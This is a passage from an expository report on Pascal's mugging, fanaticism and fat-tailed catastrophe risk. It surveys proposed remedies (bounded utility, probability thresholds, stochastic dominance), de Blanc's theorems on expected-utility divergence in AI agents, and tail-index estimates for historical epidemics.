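*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that abandoning expected value, the obvious response, is not enough. In its story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by a tenth of a percent, and each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, the ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night. *Tiny probabilities of great value* discusses the same story and observes that stopping after ten trades would have given ten billion years with a probability of 99%.

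Every theory of how to rank such gambles must have at least one of three properties:

- **Recklessness.** For any sure payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some finite payoff that is better to have at that probability than the sure payoff for certain. This is nearly identical to what other philosophers call fanaticism.
- **Timidity.** There is some payoff x, and some pair of nearly equal probabilities, such that x at the higher probability is at least as good as any finite payoff whatever at the lower one. This holds however strictly one defines "nearly equal".
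- **Non-transitivity.** Some A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof follows the devil's trades:

1. Start with a sure payoff.
2. If timidity is false, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in probability.
3. A finite number of slight falls leads from certainty down to any probability above zero.
4. If betterness is transitive, the last gamble in the chain is better than the sure payoff. That is recklessness.

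The proof does not use expected value or require that value be measurable in numbers. A person who rejects the mugger's arithmetic must therefore still say which trade to refuse, or explain how each trade can be an improvement when the whole series is not.

Recklessness causes problems beyond muggings. Beckstead and Thomas use it to build a gamble that is better than each of its possible outcomes. For any payoff x₀, recklessness guarantees an x₁ so large that a half chance of it beats x₀, an x₂ so large that a quarter chance of it beats x₁, and so on without end. The gamble offers a half chance of x₁, a quarter chance of x₂, an eighth chance of x₃ and so on. A reckless player would give back any prize for another turn. Reckless people also accept Pascal's original wager, because if a tiny chance of some finite payoff beats a sure good, the same chance of an infinite payoff must beat it too.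 Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilization that could build a utopia but spends nearly all its resources on the search for an infinite payoff, even as it becomes more confident, though never certain, that none exists.

For catastrophes, the relevant payoffs are losses. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) considers both gains and losses, and asks whether one should accept any finite sacrifice to avoid a tiny probability of an astronomical loss. Beckstead and Thomas consider timidity even less plausible for losses than for gains. Perhaps a person can have so many good years that further ones hardly matter, but additional years of misery do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

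In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) proposes a fourth option, which is to stop using formal decision theory for such cases. Physicists do not apply general relativity to every problem, and decision theory may have limits too. Schwitzgebel says one may disregard its results below some vague level of improbability. In the comments, Richard Chappell objects that the trilemma applies to a person's dispositions as much as to theories. Anyone disposed to choose in some way at every step of the devil's chain will be reckless, timid or non-transitive, with or without a formula. Schwitzgebel answers that it is reasonable not to commit in advance. But a person who takes this view cannot use a general principle to call the mugger's victim irrational.

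### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Few philosophers have defended fanaticism except as an unavoidable consequence of expected value theory. Wilkinson defends it in *In defence of fanaticism* without relying on that theory. The paper opens with a choice between two uses of $2,000. One is certain to save a person from malaria. The other funds research with a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of one day allowing infinitely many blissful lives on computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. Wilkinson's intuition is that one should save the person, but Wilkinson argues that this intuition is mistaken.

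Part of the case for fanaticism is that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In experiments Wilkinson cites, jurors are as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million, and many people asked about a medical operation considered a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than no risk. This weakens the intuition against fanaticism, but it also weakens the intuitions that support it, because the chain of trades relies on the judgement that 10^100 lives are vastly better than 10^99, and nobody has a reliable feeling for numbers that large.

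A stronger argument concerns scale. Suppose fanaticism is false, so that some small probability ε of a prize never beats a sure value v, however large the prize. Now consider sure amounts smaller than v. There are two possibilities:

- Some smaller amount does lose to an ε chance of a large enough prize. Then multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor can reverse the ranking, although the two options keep exactly the same structure.
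- No positive amount loses, however trifling. Then somewhere between ε and 1 there are two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that a trifling benefit at the higher one beats any benefit at all at the lower one.

Wilkinson finds both absurd. The first seems much easier to accept, because people already do something like it when they insure a house but not an umbrella. Wilkinson replies that money brings diminishing benefits, while moral value by definition does not. This reply is persuasive if every additional life adds the same amount of value, as Wilkinson assumes, but less so to anyone who doubts that assumption.

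The Egyptology argument is an objection to the first possibility. Suppose that N good lives have a value of N/(N + 10 billion), which never exceeds 1. If nobody else has ever lived, adding a million lives for certain is worth 0.0001 and a 0.015% chance of adding ten billion is worth 0.000075, so the certain million is better. If a trillion people have already lived good lives, both options add far less value, but the gamble adds about one and a half times as much as the certain million. The right choice therefore depends on how many people lived well in the distant past, which neither option affects, so a philanthropist would have to consult historians of ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas make the same argument about distant galaxies.

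Kosonen has since explained that two of the principles behind this argument contradict each other when used without restriction. The first is that improving a gamble's outcomes without changing their probabilities improves the gamble. The second is that parts of the world unaffected by a choice never matter to it. In a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson replies to objections by Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell and maintains that the premises the argument needs can still be defended. The dispute has narrowed to how far one can weaken the second principle. Anyone who rejects it completely must accept that what happened in ancient Egypt can matter to a choice made today.

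Wilkinson also discusses the argument that maximizing expected value makes sense only for someone who can repeat the gamble. The philosopher Bradley Monton points out that people have one short life, so they will almost certainly never win a gamble with a minute chance of success. Wilkinson replies that a great many people make moral choices, and their gambles average out. But Earth has too few people for this to work when the probabilities are tiny. If eight billion people each took a thousand independent gambles with a 10⁻²⁰ chance of success, the probability that even one succeeded would be less than one in ten million. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, which would support the reply but is a large assumption about cosmology.

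Kosonen gives a darker example, in which Satan offers humanity a coin toss every fifty years. Heads brings an unimaginable number of happy planets, and tails brings fifty years of torment for everyone on Earth. The chance that heads comes up even once in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex, or 1 in 10^(10^100). Maximizers of expected value accept every time, on one planet after another, and the universe almost certainly ends up without joy, even though refusing is the policy that nearly always turns out best.

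### Bounded utility

If utility has an upper limit, so does the value of any reward the mugger can promise. Bostrom's Pascal could keep his wallet by holding that no life, however long, is worth more than 10 quadrillion happy days, or about 27 trillion years. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory already require a bound. Without one, there could be a gamble so good that any chance of it, however small, would beat a sure good, which one of the axioms rules out. The usual justification for maximizing expected utility therefore does not support the unbounded utility that the mugger relies on. But the axioms do not determine how high the bound is, and a high enough bound leaves Pascal as vulnerable as before.

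The limits on utility that economists proposed in response to Weitzman's dismal theorem don't solve Pascal's mugging. Pindyck and Millner limited how bad it can be for a person to lose all consumption. But the mugger raises the stakes by adding people, and the total stakes have no limit unless additional lives count for less and less.

The main objection to bounding utility in ethics is that, near the bound, saving some very large number of people for certain counts as better than an almost certain chance of saving any larger number. Beckstead and Thomas describe a choice between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close to the bound, avoiding the extra second of misery is worth more than the additional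 years of happy life. Kosonen adds that if the value of the world is the sum of people's wellbeing, bounding its utility sometimes favours gambles that are worse for some people and better for nobody.

A bound on value can even encourage bets on the improbable. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, historians in a utopia cannot rule out that earlier generations faked records of a happy past. If the records are true, the world is already near the maximum value, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing, whereas helping even a few people adds much more if the records are fake. The bounded theory can therefore favor an action that helps only a few people, and only if the records are fake, over one that helps everyone alive if they are true.

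### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to refuse the mugger is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Monton, who defends it, calls it Nicolausian discounting. It excludes benefits that are too improbable, but doesn't limit how much people must sacrifice for probable ones. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends thresholds against Beckstead and Thomas, makes this distinction, noting that a theory can demand enormous sacrifices without being fanatical if it demands them only when success is likely.

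Kosonen collects three proposed thresholds:

| Proposed by | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the chances that a 47-year-old and a 37-year-old man die within a day |
| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row |

Monton thinks people can choose their own threshold, within reason. His would let Pascal refuse Bostrom's mugger, where the probability is one in 10 quadrillion, but not Balfour's, where it is one in a quadrillion. The first two thresholds would let Pascal refuse both muggers, but they would also rule out guarding against one-in-a-million risks. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* observes that people routinely and sensibly guard against risks of that size.

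The more basic difficulty with ignoring small probabilities is that the result depends on how outcomes are divided. A 1-in-100 risk of extinction per century, spread evenly, is a risk of about 1 in 5.3 billion in any given minute. Someone who treats extinction in each minute as a separate outcome, and ignores every outcome with a probability below one in a million, will therefore ignore the whole century's risk. Monton's threshold is lower, but the risk in each tenth of a millisecond falls below it. Kosonen calls this the outcome individuation problem. It would be absurd to ignore a large total risk because it can be divided finely, but the simple version of the rule gives no reason to prefer one division to another.

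Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting. It ranks an action's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at each end, where the total probability of anything at least as bad or at least as good falls below the threshold. Dividing the outcomes more finely does not change their order, so the trick with minutes no longer works. Kosonen argues that this version would not usually ignore extinction, however improbable it is. Some possible futures are worse than extinction, for example because of vast suffering, and others are far better. If neither group's total probability is below the threshold, extinction lies between the two ignored ends and still counts. The rule would instead ignore the very best futures, perhaps including those in which people settle other galaxies.

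Tail discounting is still timid, especially near the threshold. Under this rule, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a percent.

Kosonen's other main objection is that people who discount small probabilities are vulnerable to money pumps, sequences of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone values money in proportion to its amount and ignores every probability below one in a million. They hold ticket A, which gives a 1-in-100,000 chance of $1 billion if a 1-in-1,000 draw succeeds. Ticket B pays $1,000 if the same draw succeeds.

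1. Before the draw, ticket A has a 1-in-100-million chance of paying, which they ignore. Ticket B is worth $1 in expectation, so they pay 50 cents to exchange A for B.
2. If the draw succeeds, ticket A has a 1-in-100,000 chance of paying, which they no longer ignore. It is now worth $10,000 in expectation and B is worth $1,000, so they pay another dollar to change back.

They end up with the ticket they started with and $1.50 less. If the draw fails, they have lost 50 cents for nothing.

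Someone who foresaw this would refuse the first trade, but they could still lose money another way. If they hold ticket B with a free option to exchange it for A after the draw, they know that they would use the option. Because they currently consider A worthless, they will pay to cancel the option, even though they could get the same result for free by not using it. A person with enough resolve could stick to the original plan, but they would have to turn down a trade they prefer when the time comes. Kosonen examines several such policies and still regards the money pump as a difficult challenge for discounting.

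### Penalizing large promises

The third response keeps the decision rule but changes the probabilities. Bostrom's Pascal did this at first by trusting the mugger less as the promised sum grew. If the probability that a promise of N will be kept is at most k/N, for some fixed k, then the promise's expected value cannot exceed k, however much the mugger offers.

The difficulty is to find a reason for the penalty other than that it gives the desired answer. Yudkowsky considered making hypotheses less probable the more computing time and memory they require, and called this a hack. It would favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, since that universe takes far less computation than one full of real stars. In a comment quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson said that others had proposed a low prior probability for states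 of the world in which very many people are hurt. He thought it more promising to assume that such states have little correlation with what any random person claims to be able to bring about. This assumption doesn't penalise the hypothesis that the galaxies are real, and it has some logic behind it, because if a very large number of people exist, only a few can be in a position to decide the fate of all the rest.

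But a penalty proportional to N can be so severe that no evidence overcomes it. Kosonen remarks that if the mugger took Pascal to the Seventh Dimension, where he claims to come from, Pascal ought to take the offer more seriously. With a prior of 10⁻³⁰, evidence that raised the odds a trillionfold would still leave a probability of only 10⁻¹⁸. With a prior of one in 3^^^^3, nothing Pascal could see in a lifetime would make a noticeable difference. The penalty is also of limited use against Balfour, because the 10¹⁶ future lives come from an estimate of how long the Earth will stay habitable, not from a stranger's promise. Pascal can reasonably penalize only the claim that all those lives depend on a pint.

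### Uncertainty about the right theory

Since every option has serious costs, a reasonable person might divide their confidence among several theories. Beckstead and Thomas show that this can lead straight back to recklessness. Suppose each theory ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does the person, who also prefers one gamble to another whenever at least one of the theories prefers it and none disagrees. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions:

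u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Every theory has a weight above zero, so if just one of them has unbounded utility, the weighted sum is unbounded too, however little confidence the person has in that theory. The stakes according to that theory then outweigh those of all the others. One way to avoid this is to follow only the theory the person finds most credible, as the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman propose. But the person then gives no weight to a theory they consider only slightly less likely to be true.

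## Where the two theories meet

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal can refuse the mugger as long as his trust in the mugger's promises falls at least as fast as the promised rewards grow. In the statistics of disasters, almost the same condition determines whether a power law has a finite mean, so the fat-tail and Pascalian arguments meet at a tail index of 1, where the mean becomes infinite.

### The threshold at alpha 1

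Suppose Pascal gives a probability of N^(−α) to receiving at least N happy days. A promise of N days is then worth N × N^(−α) = N^(1−α) days to him. This value shrinks as N grows if α is above 1, but if α is below 1 it increases, and the mugger can win by naming a large enough number.

An expected loss takes in every possible size at once. For a loss X that is never negative, it equals the area under the curve of exceedance probabilities:

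E[X] = ∫ P(X > x) dx, from 0 to infinity

For a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, the area is finite only when alpha is above 1. The table shows how much each range of sizes adds to the expected loss.

| Size of loss | Alpha 1.5 | Alpha 1 | Alpha 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2.05 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.65 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.21 | 2.3 | 22 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.06 | 2.3 | 68 |

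At an alpha of exactly 1, the mugger gains nothing by promising more, but each tenfold range of outcomes adds another 2.3 to the expected value, without limit. The St Petersburg game, an old gambling puzzle, has this borderline tail. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins 2^n roubles for n heads, so the chance of winning at least 2^n roubles is 1 in 2^n. Each possible n adds half a rouble to the expected winnings, so they are infinite.

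*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue at this borderline. Pascal gives a promise of x days of bliss a probability of 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so every promise is worth less than a millionth of a day to him. He also puts the chance that the mugger will promise exactly n days at 1 in 2^n. The mugger then introduces his boss, who has arranged for 2^n other muggers to make the same promise silently. The two factors of 2^n cancel, leaving Pascal to add up infinitely many terms that approach a millionth of a day. He divides the total by 1,000 quadrillion because he doubts the story, but it is still infinite. A credence that falls exponentially would avoid this, but the mugger objects that Pascal has chosen it only to keep his wallet.

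A researcher who fits a power law to disasters estimates alpha from the data rather than choosing it to suit a conclusion. But the fit is only good up to the largest event on record, and an infinite mean always comes from larger events, where the curve may be as much a guess as the tiny probabilities in Pascalian arguments.

### De Blanc's theorems

Yudkowsky's imaginary AI, which gives simpler hypotheses higher probabilities, fails the condition badly. The mathematician de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with its observations. The probabilities must not fall below some positive function that a computer could calculate. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, its expected utility does not converge for any untried action.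 The proof runs as follows:

1. Put all computer programs in a numbered list, and let B(j) be the largest output of any of the first j programs that finish.
2. B(j) exceeds any given computable function at infinitely many values of j.
3. For each of these outputs, some hypothesis fits everything the agent has seen and predicts a utility at least that large.
4. The probabilities of these hypotheses have a computable lower limit, so they cannot always shrink fast enough to offset B(j).
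5. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a probability times utility of at least 1 in size, and the sum cannot converge.

The theorem covers every unbounded computable utility function, even one that grows only with the logarithm of the number of lives. Giving each additional life less value therefore does not avoid the theorem's result unless the total value has a limit. In the table's terms, this agent's beliefs have a tail fatter than any power law, as if alpha were zero.

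De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. Gathering evidence does not solve the agent's problem, because correctly predicting the observations never makes a hypothesis less probable. De Blanc suggests considering fewer hypotheses or changing the utility function, and thinks bounding utility may be the simplest remedy.

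Hanson's proposal, that few people can be in a position to affect very many others, moves the agent to the borderline. Yudkowsky's later essay *Pascal's Muggle* explains that the importance of a mugger's claim then depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the number of lives. Yudkowsky tentatively favours combining this penalty with a penalty for complexity. Together they keep the total finite, because the size penalty cancels the number of lives and the complexity-based probabilities add up to no more than 1.

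### What a cap on deaths changes

No disaster can kill more people than exist. With an alpha of 1 and a minimum of one death, the mean is infinite only because the distribution includes death tolls larger than the world's population. If every event that would exceed 8.2 billion deaths is counted as killing everyone, the expected loss per event is 1 + ln(8.2 billion), or about 24 deaths.

The fat-tail argument still holds with the cap. In half of all records of 1,000 such events, no event kills more than about 1,440 people, yet events deadlier than that account for 70% of the expected loss. The average from a typical record is therefore still far too low.

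The Pascalian argument applies again if future generations count. The loss from extinction then includes every later life it prevents, as well as the 8.2 billion people alive at the time. The last column below adds the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's estimate to the loss from an event that kills everyone.

| Alpha | Expected loss without a cap | With a cap of 8.2 billion | Chance that an event kills everyone | Expected loss including future lives |
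|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 740 trillion | 16 |
| 1 | infinite | 24 | 1 in 8.2 billion | 1.2 million |
| 0.5 | infinite | 181,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 110 billion |

In the first row, extinction is so improbable that the cap makes no visible difference. But with Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, the expected loss in that row rises from 3 lives to 1.3 billion, and almost all of it comes from an event with a probability of 1 in 740 trillion. If the number of future lives is unlimited, the expected loss is too.

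These figures assume that a single curve describes disasters of every size, from one death to human extinction. Data on smaller disasters could not settle whether this is true. Killing the final survivors in remote places might be much harder than the curve implies, or some dangers might be able to kill everyone without often causing smaller disasters that kill a few thousand.

### Taleb's precautionary principle

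In *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb and colleagues (2014) combine the two arguments. They hold that nobody should take an action that might severely harm the public at large without near-certainty that it is safe. They apply this principle only to harm that can spread through a whole system and has a fat tail, and recommend ordinary risk management for other risks.

Part of their case rests on fat tails. Independent shocks tend to average out, so their total has a thin tail. When the parts of a system depend on one another, one failure can set off others, and the largest event may account for nearly all the harm. Their example is the financial crash of 2008, which followed two decades of stability that had reassured people who relied on past data. This argument does not require an infinite loss, and they note in their appendix that a power law has a finite mean when its exponent is above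 1.

The infinity comes from a separate step, in which Taleb and colleagues measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts. Extinction lasts forever, so they call its harm infinite and conclude that no benefit could outweigh any chance of it. This is the reasoning of Pascal's wager, with extinction in place of the loss of heaven. The infinity depends on how people value the loss, as it does in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

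If ruin is an infinite loss, the shape of the tail makes no difference, because a thin tail can also give ruin a probability above zero. The principle would then forbid actions that Taleb and colleagues want to allow. They consider the worry that scratching one's nose could end life on Earth through a chain of tiny effects, and reply that nature has survived trillions of small disturbances. But surviving a trillion independent trials shows, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of ruin in each is below about 3 in a trillion. That bound is low enough to justify scratching one's nose if extinction is a finite loss, but not if the loss is infinite.

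It is also questionable whether extinction is an infinite harm, since it would be one only if humanity would otherwise have lasted forever. And if lasting forever makes a harm infinite, it does the same for a benefit, such as a technology that permanently saves humanity from some other danger. But Taleb and colleagues assume that benefits must be finite.

Their paper contains a further argument, about repeated exposure, which needs neither a fat tail nor an infinite cost. If each exposure carries an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin within n exposures is:

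1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

If each exposure independently carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% after 100 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and 99% after 46,000. This is a form of the ordinary-probability argument, because repetition turns a small probability into an ordinary one. It is also a good answer to someone who considers each exposure separately and dismisses it because its risk is small.

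The argument depends on people taking the risk that many times and on the risk staying roughly constant. If each exposure were half as dangerous as the one before, the total chance of ruin could never exceed 2 in 10,000. Taleb and colleagues say that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable, but that follows only if the exposures continue indefinitely. With a risk of 10⁻²⁰ each time, 10,000 exposures give a total risk of only 10⁻¹⁶.

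### Stochastic dominance and the size of the universe

So far in this report, fat tails have made extreme outcomes harder to ignore. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) uses them, without relying on expected value, to separate long shots that people must take from those they may decline.

One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every payoff level and a higher chance of reaching at least one. A ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads. Nearly all decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option. Tarsney proposes that this is the only rule, so any option is permissible unless another dominates it.

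On its own, the rule is very weak. It lets someone choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. But people who care about the total value in the world are also uncertain how much value it contains apart from their own choices. This background uncertainty, as Tarsney calls it, makes the rule much stricter.

Suppose a gamble has an equal chance of saving two lives or causing one death. For any level x of total value, the gamble can lift the world above x if the background value is within two units below x, and can push it below x if the background value is within one unit above. The first interval is twice as wide as the second. So if the probability density of the background value never changes by more than a factor of two within three units, the gamble raises the chance of reaching each level and therefore dominates doing nothing.

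A bell curve fails this condition because it falls ever more steeply away from its centre. An exponential tail can meet it, and so can a power law, if the distribution is wide enough. Tarsney's term "large tails" therefore covers the exponential as well as fat tails. In one example the background has exponential tails and a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its centre:

| Gamble, with a 50% chance of causing one death | Chance of success needed for higher expected value | Chance needed for dominance |
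|---|---|---|
| Saves 2 lives if it succeeds | 25% | 25.2% |
| Saves 2,000 lives if it succeeds | 0.025% | 0.30% |

Dominance and expected value require almost the same chance of success for the modest prize. For the large prize, dominance requires a chance 12 times as high as expected value does, and making the prize even larger would hardly lower that requirement.

The same thing happens when the alternative is to save one life for certain. A long shot with probability p can raise the chance of reaching any level of total value by at most p, however big the prize. If the middle half of the background distribution is s lives wide, saving one life raises the chance of reaching a level near the centre by roughly 1/s. The long shot therefore cannot dominate unless p is at least about 1/s. Tarsney considers a billion lives a cautious figure for s, so the threshold is about one in a billion.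 A 10⁻³⁰ chance of saving 10⁵² lives is far below that, so people may decline the gamble even though it saves 10²² lives in expectation.

This threshold avoids the trick of dividing a risk into minutes because it applies to the combined probability of a set of outcomes. But it gives less protection against Pascalian arguments than it first appears. One in a billion is a thousand times lower than one in a million, and Tarsney thinks s is probably much larger than a billion. If s were 10²⁰, the rule could require people to accept gambles with a probability of around 10⁻²⁰. The less they knew about the universe, the more extreme the gambles they might have to take. Tarsney accepts such results because he thinks the case for dominance is stronger than anyone's intuitions about long shots.

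Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to treat options as incomparable whenever neither dominates, and would keep dominance as a backup for when expected values fail. Such failures may be common. To support the assumption of large tails, Tarsney uses a prior whose density falls like V^(−5/3), where V is the volume of a finite universe. This corresponds to an alpha of 2/3, so the expected volume is infinite.

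### Wilkinson's undefined future

Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the expected value of humanity's future may not exist. The argument does not assume that any outcome has infinite value. It starts from a time so distant that present evidence says almost nothing about what happens afterwards, and models life after that as clusters spread through space:

1. The expansion of the universe carries the clusters so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach the others.
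2. Each cluster may die out or found a new one, and founding is at least as likely as dying out.
3. Total value is proportional to the number of years that all the clusters last, added together.
4. That value is equally likely to be positive or negative, because future lives might be happy or miserable.

Wilkinson replaces the resulting distribution with the Aquila game, a simpler distribution that behaves similarly. Its density falls like |v|^(−3/2) in both directions, which corresponds to an alpha of 1/2. The good outcomes contribute plus infinity to the expected value and the bad ones minus infinity, so the sum is undefined. It stays undefined even if good futures are more likely than bad ones, because both infinities remain.

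The result depends on the assumption about founding and dying out, because if each cluster were even slightly more likely to die out than to found another, the expected number of cluster-years would be finite. Wilkinson replies that nobody can give the model a probability of zero, and that giving it even a tiny weight in a mixture with any other forecast leaves the expected value undefined. This reply combines the two arguments, since the model supplies the fat tail and the refusal to ignore any probability above zero means that tail determines every decision.

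Expected value theory could not then rank saving a child above doing nothing. It could not even rank two breakfast cereals as equally good when the choice between them makes no known difference to the future. Stochastic dominance, used as Sempere suggests, can rank both pairs, because saving the child improves the chance of reaching every level of total value and the cereals give identical chances.

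Wilkinson considers two broader remedies. The first gives progressively less weight to very large gains and losses, which can make the expectation finite but gives up risk neutrality. The second extends expected value theory. A simple extension lines up the outcomes of two options by rank, worst with worst and best with best, and averages the differences. It recommends saving the child, but cannot compare two different probabilities of extinction. Wilkinson therefore turns to stronger extensions that can compare them, and concludes that they may save risk-neutral ethics. A cruder remedy is to ignore the best and worst millionth of outcomes, which would make all these expectations finite.

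### Two tests for any argument

A limit on the size of gains and losses removes every infinity in this section. Ignoring sufficiently small probabilities removes the infinities that come from fat tails, but the infinite loss from ruin remains whenever ruin is too likely to ignore. Each remedy suggests a test for an argument about catastrophe. The first test is whether the proposed action is still worthwhile when the loss is capped at the lives of the 8.2 billion people now alive. The second is whether it is still worthwhile without any benefit that has less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring.

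| Argument | Original expected loss or benefit | With the population cap | With the probability cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters with an alpha of 1.5 and a minimum of one death | 3 deaths per event | 3 | 2.97 |
| An action that lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points | 8.2 million lives | 8.2 million | 8.2 million |
| A 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin, with ruin given an infinite cost | infinite | 820,000 lives | infinite |
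| A 10⁻⁸ reduction in extinction risk, with 10¹⁶ future lives | 100 million lives | 82 | 0 |
| The pint in Balfour's pub | 10 lives | 0.000008 | 0 |

The tests detect different things. An argument that fails the population cap depends on future generations or on an infinite value, but it need not involve a minute probability. For example, a $10 trillion programme that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would save an expected 82,000 of the people now alive, at a cost of about $122 million each. Its defenders would have to appeal to future lives, but not to a Pascalian probability.

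The opposite case is an argument that fails only the probability cut-off. For example, reducing extinction risk by 10⁻⁸ for $10 million would cost about $122,000 per expected life saved, counting only people now alive. That may be good value, but the money will almost certainly make no difference. An argument that fails both tests is fully Pascalian. It may still be right, since Wilkinson and others defend fanaticism, but it depends on such a defence being sound.

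The cut-off test should use the difference-making probability of the whole programme over its whole duration. Kosonen's cautious rate for AI safety is that $10,000 lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 10 billion. At that rate, a single $10,000 donation fails the cut-off. If the rate stays the same, a $1 billion programme of 100,000 such donations lowers the probability by one in 100,000 and passes.

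## Severity records: how fat the tails of real disasters are

How much rare extremes add to expected loss depends on alpha, which researchers have estimated for epidemics, wars and cyberattacks. Most estimates are below 1, where a power law has an infinite mean unless something caps the losses. But the estimates depend on a few large events, and applying any of them to AI requires a further argument.

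### Estimating a tail index

The simplest method, the Hill estimator, uses only the events above a chosen threshold:

1. Divide the size of each of these events by the threshold.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each ratio.
3. Average the logarithms.
4. Divide 1 by that average to get the estimate of alpha.

If events above the threshold tend to exceed it by a large factor, alpha is small. With n events above the threshold, the standard error of the alpha estimate is about alpha divided by the square root of n. A high threshold leaves very few events, but a lower one brings in smaller events that may not follow a power law at all.

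*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The table gives Hill estimates for the largest of them. In each row, the threshold is the death toll of the next-largest epidemic.

| Epidemics used | Threshold (deaths) | Alpha | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 largest | 30 million | 1.03 | 0.59 |
| 5 largest | 10 million | 0.63 | 0.28 |
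| 9 largest | 2 million | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 24 largest | 200,000 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

If the tail followed a true power law, the estimate would be the same at every threshold, apart from chance variation. Here it rises with the threshold, which may mean the tail gets thinner further out, but the top rows contain too few epidemics to tell. The average death toll also depends heavily on the Black Death, which accounts for 39% of all deaths on the list. Without it, the average would fall from 4.9 million to 3.0 million.

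### Epidemics

For their main result, Cirillo and Taleb fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the 25 epidemics above a threshold of 200,000 deaths. This distribution gradually becomes a power law above the threshold. They estimate 1/alpha at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, which puts alpha at about 0.62, with a 95% range from roughly 0.4 to 1.7. They concede in a footnote that more data might show the mean to be finite, though they think an infinite mean is more likely.

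They also checked whether bad historical data could explain the result. In 10,000 altered copies of the list, they changed every death toll at random by up to 20%, and in another 10,000 they deleted up to seven epidemics. The estimates of alpha stayed below 1. These checks address errors in the list, but they don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 25 large epidemics.

To allow for the cap that the world's population puts on deaths, Cirillo and Taleb use a method from their earlier study of wars, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015). They stretch the scale of death tolls until the cap lies at infinity:

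z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

Here y is the real death toll, H is the world's population and L is the smallest toll under study. With H at 7.7 billion, the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths become 138.7 million, a toll of half the population becomes 5.3 billion, and a toll of 99% becomes 35 billion. Fitting the curve to these stretched numbers and then converting it back into real deaths gives a finite mean. For epidemics above the threshold, that mean is 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the record.

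Corral (2020) points out in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* that the stretching hardly changes the figure for any recorded epidemic, so it has almost no effect on the estimate of alpha. The higher mean comes from assuming that the curve continues past the Black Death to the cap.

Corral's main criticism is that a lognormal distribution fits the same 72 epidemics equally well. A lognormal tail eventually falls faster than any power law, and its mean is finite even without a cap on the death toll. Records that Corral simulated from a lognormal distribution were indistinguishable from the real one. A simple power law with an alpha of 0.34 also fits the epidemics above about 33,000 deaths. The next table shows what each of the three fitted curves implies about an epidemic that has killed more than 1,000 people.

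| Chance of killing at least | Share in the record | Power law, alpha 0.34 | Generalized Pareto, alpha 0.62 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8.3% | 8.4% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 100 million | 1.4% | 3.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion | 0 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.25% |

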